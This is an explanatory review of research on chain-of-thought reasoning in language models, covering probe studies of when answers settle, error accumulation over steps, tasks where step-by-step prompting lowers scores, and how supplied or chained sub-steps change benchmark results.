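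In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five small models from 2024 just before the models began to write, to predict whether they would answer "yes" or "no". Each probe was scored on how well it separated the two cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social norms, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Logical deduction, where the answer was hardest to predict, was also the task on which writing out steps raised accuracy most.

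The same relationship does not hold between models. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from steps, rising from 65.4% to 89.6%, yet its answers were also the easiest to predict. The probes predict the model's own answer, whether right or wrong, so a successful prediction before the first step does not mean that the model has already solved the problem.

Two larger reasoning models show a similar difference between tasks. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on a cleaned-up version of MMLU and on GPQA Diamond. On MMLU, probes could often identify the final answer near the start of the chain of thought, long before a reader of the text could. On GPQA Diamond, the answer became detectable gradually as the model reasoned. Stopping the models as soon as a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but only 30% on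 GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the text the models wrote on MMLU, the easier benchmark, was therefore unnecessary for the score.

On strictly serial tasks, the answer appears very late. In *No Global Plan in Chain-of-Thought*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B whether a given digit occurred an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 50% until the model had counted the last digit, when the probability jumped to 94%, even though the whole sequence was in the prompt and the model could have worked out the answer in advance. On common-sense questions, the probe picked up an early signal, but across almost all the tasks, relying on this signal gave lower accuracy than asking the model for a direct answer. Xu and colleagues describe this signal as a vague gist of the answer, not the result of a hidden plan.

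Kudo and colleagues found the same pattern in more detail using arithmetic puzzles. In puzzles with two operations, a probe of Qwen2.5-7B could identify the final answer only 18% of the time before the written steps began, but nearly always by the end. The probe could identify the intermediate value about 50% of the time before the steps began, which suggests that the model had started the first operation but had not finished the calculation.

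Even when a model needs to write out steps, it does not need all of them. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut chains of thought after every sentence and asked three reasoning models for an answer each time. They kept only the cases in which reasoning had clearly helped. Confidence in the final answer usually rose in one large jump, on average near the middle of the text. The jump came after 13 to 23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 and after 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. In a further test, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. Sentences after the jump often appeared to check or question the answer, but they rarely affected it.

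A probe may detect the next word and not a settled decision, because just before a model writes a word, its internal state has to contain whatever it needs to produce that word. This weakness bears on several of these findings. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this at points where Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention a wrong option on the way to a correct answer. A probe identified the option about to appear 97% of the time, but the eventual answer only 22%, close to the 19% expected by chance. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. Han and colleagues could not tell which change caused the reversal.

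The late jump that Xu and colleagues observed comes just before the model states its answer, so it may partly reflect this effect. The probe may also have missed an answer that was present earlier, which a different probe might have found. The experiments that change the text or the internal state are less open to these objections because they measure the effect on the answer. They indicate that in multi-step arithmetic and mathematics, the model relies heavily on the written steps up to the point where its answer settles. For questions that mainly require recall, the model has often settled on an answer before it writes much, which would explain why steps add so little to those scores.

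## Why can writing out steps lower a score?

When a model can already answer in one pass, writing out steps adds little and can lower its score. Each step is another chance to make a mistake, and a wrong rule or irrelevant detail in the steps can carry over into the answer.

### Errors accumulate

Suppose a task takes n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single uncorrected error spoils the answer. The chance of success is then:

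P(success) = pⁿ

If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, its chance of getting every step right is 0.90 for 10 steps, 0.61 for 50 and 0.37 for 100. Writing out the steps lowers the score if the model's direct answer is more likely to be correct than the full chain of steps. For example, a model that recognises a 50-step problem and answers it directly with 70% accuracy would lose 9 points by working through it.

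In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to show that a model with accuracy p per step can take ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps before its chance of success falls to s. That chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and after about 693 steps at 99.9%.

They then tested models on a task that requires no planning or recall. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the researchers name one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Five of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time, far sooner than it would have with a constant accuracy of 99%.

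The models' error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, and it fell further as the share of errors increased. One mistake therefore makes the next more likely. Larger models lost less accuracy when the history was long, but size did not reduce the effect of errors in it. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on kept their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong.

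Self-correction can also raise or lower the score. If a model repairs a share c of its errors, its success rate per step becomes p + (1 − p)c. With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, the rate rises to 0.999, and success over 50 steps rises from 61% to 95%. But a model that checks its work may also change steps that were right. If it also spoils 1% of those, the rate per step drops to about 0.989 and success over 50 steps to 58%, slightly below the 61% without checking.

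*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) found that errors grew with depth in a harder kind of task, in which twelve models had to rearrange a row of items by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78% of the puzzles that needed 10 moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. At a constant error rate of 2% per move, it would have solved 55% of the 30-move puzzles. Guo and colleagues fit the results with an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each move. Across the twelve models, which included o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy fell below 50% between 19 and 31 moves.

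The experiment by Guo and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that extended reasoning causes the failures. Longer puzzles are also harder to plan, and the study compares written reasoning against access to an exact search program, not against direct answers. Encouraging the models to reason for longer raised accuracy by about a point.

Where Sinha and colleagues did compare direct and stepwise answers, models did much better with steps. The researchers named many words at once and asked only for the final total. Answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and GPT-5 could add 2,176, both with at least 80% accuracy. Assuming GPT-5 corrected no errors along the way, it made about one per 10,000 steps. Accumulated errors limit the length of task a model can complete by writing out steps, but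 on serial tasks direct answers usually fail at much shorter lengths.

### The best length of reasoning

A model can often choose how finely to divide its work. To add the numbers from 1 to 7, it can do one addition per line in six lines, or three additions per line in two. Smaller steps are easier, but there are more of them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, describe this trade-off by giving each step two ways to fail. The model may set the step up wrongly, with probability σ, or get its result wrong, with probability E. Accuracy after N steps is then proportional to:

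[(1 − σ)(1 − E)]ᴺ

Dividing the work more finely makes E smaller, but σ stays the same and N grows. Accuracy therefore rises with the number of steps, peaks and then falls. Wu and colleagues trained small models on sums with 24 additions. One model was right 96% of the time with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24.

The number of steps that gives the highest accuracy increases with the difficulty of the problem and decreases with the ability of the model. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the best number was 14 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and 4 for the largest. The largest model's accuracy was as much as 40 points higher at its best length than at the longest. That figure is probably an overestimate, because it comes from 30 questions and the best length was chosen after the scores were known.

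Reasoning models show a similar pattern. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss rose and then fell as their reasoning got longer. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest of several attempts at the same mathematics question was right more often than a randomly chosen one, by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points depending on the model. However, a model tends to write more when it is stuck, so long attempts would fail more often even if the extra length did no harm.

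*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, addresses this problem by training models to write at different lengths. Accuracy still peaked at an intermediate length in both mathematics and programming. But the most common answer across several attempts was correct more often as length increased, even where single-attempt accuracy levelled off or fell. An evaluator who averages attempts could therefore find that longer reasoning lowers the score, while one who takes a majority vote finds that it raises the score.

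A single reasoning budget is unlikely to suit a whole benchmark. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that extra reasoning became counterproductive at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a best length that shrinks as models improve, but its tests on AIME problems showed no clear best length for the hardest group.

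### Patterns that resist explanation

People sometimes do worse when they put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, took six tasks from psychology in which this happens and gave them to models with direct and step-by-step prompts:

| Task | Effect of written steps on the models |
|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits an artificial grammar | Seven of eight models scored significantly lower |
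| Recognising a face | All six models scored lower, five of them significantly |
| Learning labels when a simple rule has exceptions | All three models needed more than twice as many rounds |
| Spotting a logical inconsistency | Large gains for some models, small losses for others |
| Judging how far to fill a cup so that it spills at a given tilt | No significant change in any of five models |
| Choosing the best of four apartments from a long list of features | Mostly gains, but one model often failed to answer |

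For the grammar task, Liu and colleagues generated 100 artificial grammars, each a set of rules for which letters may follow which. In each problem, the model saw 15 strings that followed a grammar and had to judge whether a new string belonged with them. There were 44 new strings per grammar, or 4,400 problems. Half of the new strings followed the rules and the other half had one letter replaced, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

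| Model | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not lose accuracy, although both of its scores were below Claude 3 Opus's direct score. The three other models tested, all smaller or older versions of Llama, lost about 2 points each.

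People can learn to recognise strings from such a grammar without being able to state its rules, and Liu and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in models. A model that answers directly can use many small regularities in the examples at once, but one that writes out an explanation has to pick a few and may pick the wrong ones. The scores are consistent with this account but do not test it directly.

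To save money, Liu and colleagues ran OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview on only 440 of the problems. It scored 57.7%, which was 36.3 points below the 94.0% that GPT-4o scored on the same problems when answering directly. Differences in training could account for some of this gap, because the comparison is between two models as well as two protocols. Nobody could turn off o1-preview's reasoning to get a direct score from it. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o scored about 62.5% on those 440 problems, about 31.5 points below its own direct score. On the full set, its score dropped by 23.1 points.

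In the face task, the model saw one face and had to find the same person among five candidates. All the faces in a problem matched the same description of race, gender, age group, eye colour and hair, so that description could not tell them apart. Step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 64.0% to 51.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 97.8% to 94.8%. Two of the six models scored below the 20% expected from guessing even when answering directly, so their drops in accuracy mean little.

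The third task shows how explaining can lead a model to favour a simple rule over its exceptions. Models had to learn which of two labels belonged to each of ten vehicles, going through the list up to 15 times with feedback after each guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the ten vehicles, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 rounds to learn the whole list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it wrote out steps. With written steps, it often stalled at eight correct out of ten, which is the score the simple rule gives. A prompt that firmly told the model to match licence plates removed the disadvantage, so the problem was the strategy the model chose when it wrote out its reasoning.

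Writing out steps did not consistently lower scores on the other three tasks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between models and people. The people in the original logic experiment had no training in logic, but models have seen a great deal of logic in training, and GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of logic problems rose from 53.2% to 93.9% when it wrote out steps. People do better on the cup problem when they imagine tilting the cups, which the models probably cannot do under either prompt. In the apartment task, people have to remember dozens of features, while a model can reread them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained between 10 and 14 points on this task. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 42% to 6% on the hardest choices, largely because it often gave no answer after deliberating.

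Liu and colleagues chose these six tasks because harm seemed likely, so the results don't measure how often writing out steps lowers scores in ordinary use. But they do show that human psychology can help evaluators find cases where it does. None of 100,000 random samples from Sprague and colleagues' comparisons of direct and step-by-step prompts had as large an average loss as these six tasks.

### Losing a correct answer

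A model may have the right answer early in its reasoning and then abandon it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured this in models that reason about images. They made the model answer before it wrote any reasoning, then cut its chain of thought after each line and made it answer immediately. They counted a case as harmful overthinking if the model was right at some point but wrong at the end, and as verbose if it kept writing and stayed right.

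On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, a model called VL-Rethinker scored 70.5% without reasoning and 73.0% with it. In another 11.9% of cases, it reached the right answer while reasoning but ended with a wrong one. Stopping at the first correct answer would have given 84.9%, but this requires the answer key. The figure also includes lucky guesses along the way. Guessing cannot be the whole explanation, since models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one more often on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where a lucky guess is easier. For most of the models and benchmarks tested, normal reasoning still scored higher than answering directly.

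Irrelevant information can distract a model from an easy answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts such as "You have an apple and an orange", followed by unrelated statements about probability and a request to count the fruits. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90% of the time with the most reasoning, which repeatedly returned to the irrelevant numbers. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable as its reasoning effort increased. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy dropped from 70% in its shortest attempts to 30% in its longest, but no such drop appeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget. DeepSeek-R1's longer reasoning may therefore have been more a sign of confusion than a cause of it.

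Gema and colleagues also asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing the model examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, longer reasoning did not lower accuracy, so the researchers had to design tasks to reveal the problem.

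Long reasoning can also lead models to give definite answers to questions that have none. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models correctly identified a question as having no determinate answer in 77.1% of trials when answering directly, but in only 62.1% when prompted for the most reasoning. On comparable questions that did have an answer, accuracy hardly changed.

### Losing track of an instruction

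A model can solve the main problem and still fail because it doesn't follow the user's instructions for how to write the answer. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that software can check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. Step-by-step prompting lowered the scores of 13 of 14 models. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 90.6% to 90.2%. On ComplexBench, whose instructions combine several dependent requirements, all the models did worse with step-by-step prompting.

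Li, Yu and colleagues read the replies and found two common ways that reasoning did harm. In some replies, the model focused on planning the content and missed a simple requirement, such as a word limit. In others, it added something helpful but forbidden, such as an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language. Reasoning also helped, particularly with producing a valid data format or using a rare letter a set number of times.

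Measurements inside the models suggest a reason for the losses. When the models reasoned in writing, they gave less weight to the words stating the requirements while producing the answer. This is a correlation, and Li, Yu and colleagues offer it as only a partial explanation. They also found that an extra step can sometimes reverse the loss. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet to review its draft raised its score to 87.6%, slightly above its direct score. For Llama 3 8B, the best remedy was a separate classifier that decided when to use reasoning, which brought its score back up to 69.7%.

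### Which losses remain in newer models

Most of the large losses described above come from models released in 2024 or 2025. Newer models still lose accuracy on some tasks, but the losses tend to be small, limited to particular kinds of question, or hard to separate from problems with the test.

In 2026, *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reported a large drop for an older model, o3, on HiToM, the benchmark about characters' beliefs. Its score fell from 0.838 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.693 at the highest. However, the study limited replies to 2,048 tokens for models that allowed a limit. If o3's hidden reasoning counted toward the limit, some of its replies may have ended before the answer.

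Other results from the same study point to that explanation. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is about how much English text fits in 2,048 tokens. Qwen3-8B scored 0.558 without thinking and 0.481 with it, but 0.706 when the researchers stopped its thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. This improvement would be expected if many of the unrestricted replies had run out of space. Changing the reasoning effort made little difference on the other two benchmarks. Reasoning models did worse than comparable non-reasoning ones throughout ToMATO, which uses conversations, but better throughout ToMBench, which covers a wider range of mental states.

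Thinking slightly improves newer models' overall scores on common-sense questions. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) used 100 trick questions, such as whether to walk or drive a rental car back to an agency across the street. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's score from 70.7% to 74.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 77.3% to 80.3%. But it lowered GPT-5.4's score by 26.7 points on questions about everyday physics and Claude Opus 4.6's by 20 points on questions that depend on the exact scope of a phrase. Each category contains only five questions, so one or two questions could account for either drop.

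*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* tests whether models can work out what words such as "this" refer to, and it found only small losses from more reasoning effort. GPT-5.2's score rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at its highest effort. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro each dipped at one of the higher settings, but neither model's scores varied by more than 0.024 across all its settings. In *TuringSpace* (2026), which uses interactive spatial puzzles, more effort helped only some of the four models tested.

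Losses also appear in newer open models, mainly on tasks that depend more on recognition than calculation. *SyntaxBench* found that Qwen3.6-27B handled operations on individual characters better without thinking when the prompt included one worked example. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models won on four of six benchmarks but lost on LogiQA2, which the study classes as a pattern-matching task. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that twelve models lost an average of 2.9 points on judging whether a silhouette is symmetrical, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.3 points to a gain of 0.5.

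The evidence that these mechanisms persist is stronger for some than for others. Errors still accumulate in Claude Opus 4.5, but thinking has removed Qwen3 models' tendency to repeat their own mistakes. Small losses at high effort are consistent with models overriding correct answers, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this. Liu and colleagues' results on grammars, faces and exceptions come from 2024 models, and the size of the loss varied greatly. On the face task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 3 points, while Claude 3 Opus, released a few months earlier, lost more than 14.

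## What happens when the evaluator supplies the steps?

When the evaluator supplies the steps, the model no longer has to plan, and if each step is sent in a separate call, it does not have to keep track of earlier answers either. The steps can also help in ways that have little to do with planning. A sub-question may hint at what matters, the list may specify what kind of answer each step needs, and the prompt may include worked examples. Supplied steps also lead the model to write down intermediate answers, which can raise its score regardless of who made the plan.

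### Three versions of 1,433 questions

The question about the northernmost capital comes from an experiment in which Madhwal and colleagues tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six datasets. Each question combines several facts, and the models had to answer from memory. Every model answered each question directly, then with all the sub-questions in one call, and then with one call per sub-question. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the nine models tested, judged whether the answers matched the reference answers.

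The table gives accuracy, in percent, for five of the models on two of the datasets:

| Model | Bamboogle, direct | Bamboogle, one call | Bamboogle, separate calls | MuSiQue, direct | MuSiQue, one call | MuSiQue, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 23.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.5 | 72.4 | 68.3 | 24.5 | 34.0 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.5 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 53.9 | 54.3 | 46.1 |
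| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.7 | 75.6 | 80.5 | 37.2 | 37.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 | 87.0 | 86.9 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 45.5 |

When given the whole list in one call, Qwen2.5-72B gained 26.8 points on Bamboogle, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 8.1. Averaged over all six datasets, the six open models (7 to 72 billion parameters) gained 10 to 12 points with one call and 5 to 14 with separate calls. The three commercial models changed little with one call (from a 3-point loss to a 1-point gain) and lost 3 to 4 points with separate calls.

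Gemini 2.5 Flash's loss on Bamboogle amounts to only ten questions out of the 123 in this experiment, so chance may account for part of it. The losses with separate calls are harder to attribute to chance because they appear on all six datasets for Gemini 2.5 Flash and on five of six for the other two commercial models. The largest was GPT-5.1's drop of 7.8 points on MuSiQue.

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models no longer need a supplied plan because they have learned to make their own. But GPT-5.1 ran at medium reasoning effort throughout, so its "direct" answers came after a chain of thought. The two Gemini models are also reasoning models, and Madhwal and colleagues mention no setting that limited their thinking. Across all nine models, direct replies averaged 199 tokens, far more than a one-line answer needs. For the commercial models, the experiment therefore mostly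 compares supplied steps with steps the models generated themselves. The difference between the two groups of models may depend as much on whether they were already reasoning as on their capability.

The one-call prompt also included worked examples for each dataset, while the direct prompt had only instructions. Examples can raise a model's score without any help from the plan by showing it what a good answer looks like. They probably do not explain the largest gains, since Qwen2.5-72B gained even more on Bamboogle with separate calls (29.3 points), a version for which Madhwal and colleagues mention no examples.

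A more serious gap is that nobody asked the open models to think step by step without giving them a list of sub-questions. That prompt alone might have given Qwen2.5-72B much of the same gain. In a side test, the model wrote its own sub-questions for 120 items, and human checkers accepted 103 of its lists. It could usually find a plan when asked for one, so at least part of its gain looks like an unused capability rather than a latent one.

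### Missing organisation or a shortcut

Madhwal and colleagues offer different explanations for why steps sometimes help and sometimes hurt. They suggest that when steps turn a wrong answer into a right one, the model had the facts but did not organise them. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked how many more career home runs one baseball player hit than another, in a question that described both players without naming them. Its direct answer was 142. With sub-questions, it identified Willie Mays (660 home runs) and Jackie Robinson (141), and correctly answered 519.

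When supplied steps turn a right answer into a wrong one, Madhwal and colleagues suspect that the model reached the direct answer through a shortcut, without knowing the intermediate facts. Asked directly for the birth date of the artist who painted the cover of *The Savage Frontier*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date, Larry Elmore's. When asked in a sub-question who the artist was, it named Keith Parkinson and then gave Parkinson's birth date.

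A shortcut is only one possible explanation. An exact birth date is hard to guess, so the model may have identified Elmore in one run and Parkinson in the other. In another example, when asked directly for the tallest building in California, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the Wilshire Grand Center, the reference answer, but it chose the Salesforce Tower when it followed the steps. The Wilshire Grand Center is taller only if its spire counts, so the steps may only have changed how the model measured height. Asking each sub-question many times would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that relied on a shortcut would keep getting the intermediate fact wrong.

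Most disagreements fit neither explanation. When GPT-5.1's direct and one-call answers differed, both were wrong in 67% of cases. The steps helped in 15% and hurt in 18%, and the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro are almost the same. Madhwal and colleagues attribute the cases where both answers were wrong to missing knowledge, which a plan cannot supply. These percentages are approximate. On MuSiQue, for example, they imply that the steps hurt GPT-5.1 more often than they helped, but its accuracy rose slightly.

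Some of the supposed knowledge gaps may also result from ambiguous questions. One item asks for the area of the most populous city in Punjab, and GPT-5.1 settled on Lahore, in Pakistan, at the first step. But Punjab is also an Indian state, and the reference answer of 310 square kilometres is probably the area of its largest city, Ludhiana.

### Disagreement as a warning

Comparing a model's direct answer with its stepwise answer can reveal errors even when the supplied steps do not raise accuracy. Madhwal and colleagues have the model answer directly and then again with the steps, and the system replies "I don't know" if the two answers differ in meaning. This method works to the extent that the model's correct answers stay the same while its guesses vary.

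On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1's direct and one-call answers differed on about 99 of 282 questions. The direct answer was wrong in 75% of those cases, compared with 46% of all questions, and the disagreement rule flagged 59% of the model's errors. Asking a model whether it was sure usually worked less well. For Llama 3.3 70B on Bamboogle, the follow-up question flagged 37% of errors, while the disagreement rule flagged 90%.

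The rule cannot catch an error that the model makes both times. A model that believes Amsterdam lies north of Berlin will answer "the Netherlands" directly and arrive at Amsterdam through the steps, so the two answers will agree. Such errors were common for GPT-5.1 on CRAG, where disagreement caught only 40% of its mistakes. Asking the model whether it was sure worked better there, and combining the two methods worked best. The rule also uses more than five times as many tokens as a direct answer and requires a reliable list of sub-questions for every item.

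### Supplying answers along with the steps

In Madhwal and colleagues' experiment, the model still had to find every fact. An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026, *STaD*) also supplied the answers to some steps to find out how much help a model needs. They call this help "scaffolding", which is different from the software scaffold around an agent.

A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, splits each question into steps and solves them. It then rewrites the question several times, each time building in the answer to one more step, until only the last step remains. The model being tested tries the original question first and, if it fails, every rewritten version. Its minimum scaffolding level, k, is the smallest number of solved steps it needs to reach the right answer. A model that solves the original question has k = 0, and one that fails even when only the last step remains has k = −1.

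One of their items concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, and the question asks how much she earns per day:

| Steps already solved | What the question tells the model | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 eggs, 3 eaten, 4 baked, the rest sold at $2 | 3 + 4, then 16 − 7, then 9 × 2 |
| 1 | 16 eggs, 7 used, the rest sold at $2 | 16 − 7, then 9 × 2 |
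| 2 | 9 eggs sold at $2 | 9 × 2 |

A model that fails the first two versions but answers $18 to the third has k = 2. An and colleagues would conclude that it can multiply but cannot combine subtraction with multiplication. But each model attempted each version only once, so a single slip or lucky answer can change k for an item.

An and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, a harder set of math problems, and arithmetic with dates and times. Models with similar scores could need very different amounts of help. Qwen2.5-3B and Granite 3.3 8B both solved about 32% of the date and time questions. But on 65 questions about how many meetings would fit into people's free time, Qwen2.5-3B failed 23% even when only the last step remained, while Granite 3.3 8B failed 8%. On these questions, the six models needed an average of 2.5 to 3.1 solved steps out of a possible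 four.

The researchers also tested each step on its own. The models did comparatively well at arithmetic on durations (42 to 71% correct) and at converting units of time (33 to 70%), yet these steps often kept them from answering whole questions correctly. An and colleagues conclude that testing skills separately overestimates what a model can do when it has to combine them.

Accumulating errors could explain part of this pattern, even if models have no special difficulty combining skills. A model that gets each of five steps right 70% of the time, independently, would complete only 17% of the questions. The separate tests can also underestimate a model. Qwen2.5-7B scored about 70% on each skill needed for one group of five-step questions, but solved 67% of those questions without help. On GSM8K, the models solved 78 to 94% of the full problems, but correctly picked out the numbers in a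 story only 11 to 29% of the time when that was the whole task. A step is probably harder to understand or score when it is separated from its question.

To check whether the supplied answers were what helped, An and colleagues replaced them with placeholders on questions that three models had solved only with help. Accuracy dropped from 100% to between 8 and 14%. The answers clearly mattered, but the test does not show that a plan without them is useless, because the rewritten questions may no longer contain the original numbers. For example, a model cannot work out how many eggs Janet sells if the question says only that she uses "[VALUE]" of them.

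The result also depends on how the stronger model divides up the question. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the steps instead, an average of 3.7 of each model's five most common sticking points stayed the same. So k partly reflects the model itself, but it measures the model's performance under one particular division of the question.

### One prompt or a chain of prompts

An evaluator who has a good list of steps still has to decide how to deliver it. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, compared two ways on a task in which the model chooses whether to answer a multiple-choice question or refuse. A correct answer earns points, a wrong one loses points, and a refusal scores zero. If the model believes that its answer is right with probability p, it should answer when:

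p × (reward for a correct answer) > (1 − p) × (penalty for a wrong one)

With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 8, answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being correct, p, is above 8/9, or about 89%. Even a blind guess among four options is worthwhile if the reward is 8 and the penalty is 1.

The task has three steps: answering the question, estimating confidence in the answer, and weighing the reward against the penalty. Wu, Tam and colleagues either listed all three in one prompt or chained three prompts, passing each result to the next. The table shows average scores for six models from 2024, with a penalty of 8 points for a wrong answer. A perfect score is 1.

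| Prompt | MedQA (medicine) | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Steps listed in one prompt | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Steps in chained prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Listing the steps in one prompt made almost no difference, but chaining them raised the score on all three benchmarks. Even so, a model that refused every question would have scored 0, higher than the chained average on MedQA and GPQA. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, showed the same pattern on GPQA. Chaining raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52, while listing the steps in one prompt lowered it to −1.94.

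Chaining hardly changed how often the models answered the underlying questions correctly. On GPQA, accuracy was 46% with the steps in one prompt and 48% with chained prompts. Chaining did change their decisions about whether to answer. The models explicitly calculated expected values in 9% of replies with one prompt and in 50% with chaining. They could already do this calculation in simpler settings. When answering could only lose points, they refused 93 to 99% of pure gambles, but only 6 to 42% of GPQA questions.

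The calculation cannot explain the whole improvement. GPT-4o-mini's score on MedQA rose from −0.84 with the steps in one prompt to −0.08 with chaining, although the model calculated expected values in only 1.5% of the chained replies. Chaining may also have made models more likely to refuse, whether or not they should have. This would fit the results with a reward of 8 and a penalty of 1, where chaining lowered the average score on all three benchmarks because models refused questions when they should have guessed.

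The researchers also varied what they passed from one call to the next. When they gave the call that estimated confidence only the chosen letter, without the reasoning behind it, the estimates were more accurate, and the final score was higher in 10 of 12 comparisons. Leaving out context can therefore help when that context would have made the model overconfident.

### What separate calls leave out

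A separate call can also lack information that its step requires. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports such a loss in a study of how the software around a model affects its scores on safety benchmarks. In one arrangement, called map-reduce, the model splits a question into parts, separate worker calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers. The model writes the sub-questions, but the software controls what information each call receives.

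Across six models and four benchmarks, map-reduce lowered the average share of safe responses from 75.9% to 68.6%. The largest drop was on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of whether models avoid popular misconceptions, where the score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. Gringras recorded the prompts and found option markers in half of the 150 recorded questions but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts. Because the answer options rarely reached the workers, they answered as if the questions were open-ended, and the final call had to match their answers to the options.

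Gringras then added the options to every worker prompt and retested five models on 200 questions about misconceptions and social bias. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, between 40 and 66% for three other models, and none for Llama 4 Maverick. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, which may explain part of the recovery.

Two further comparisons suggest that neither longer reasoning nor extra calls caused the lower scores under map-reduce. Asking five models to reason step by step in a single call changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions. In a separate experiment, three workers each received the whole multiple-choice question, and another call combined their answers. This produced 772 correct or safe answers out of 1,100, the same number as a single call.

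Gringras measured safety, so the results do not apply directly to capability. A score for bias or flattery can change because the model's tendencies change, even if its knowledge stays the same. On the flattery benchmark, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 18.8. It caused no significant drop on a control test of factual knowledge.

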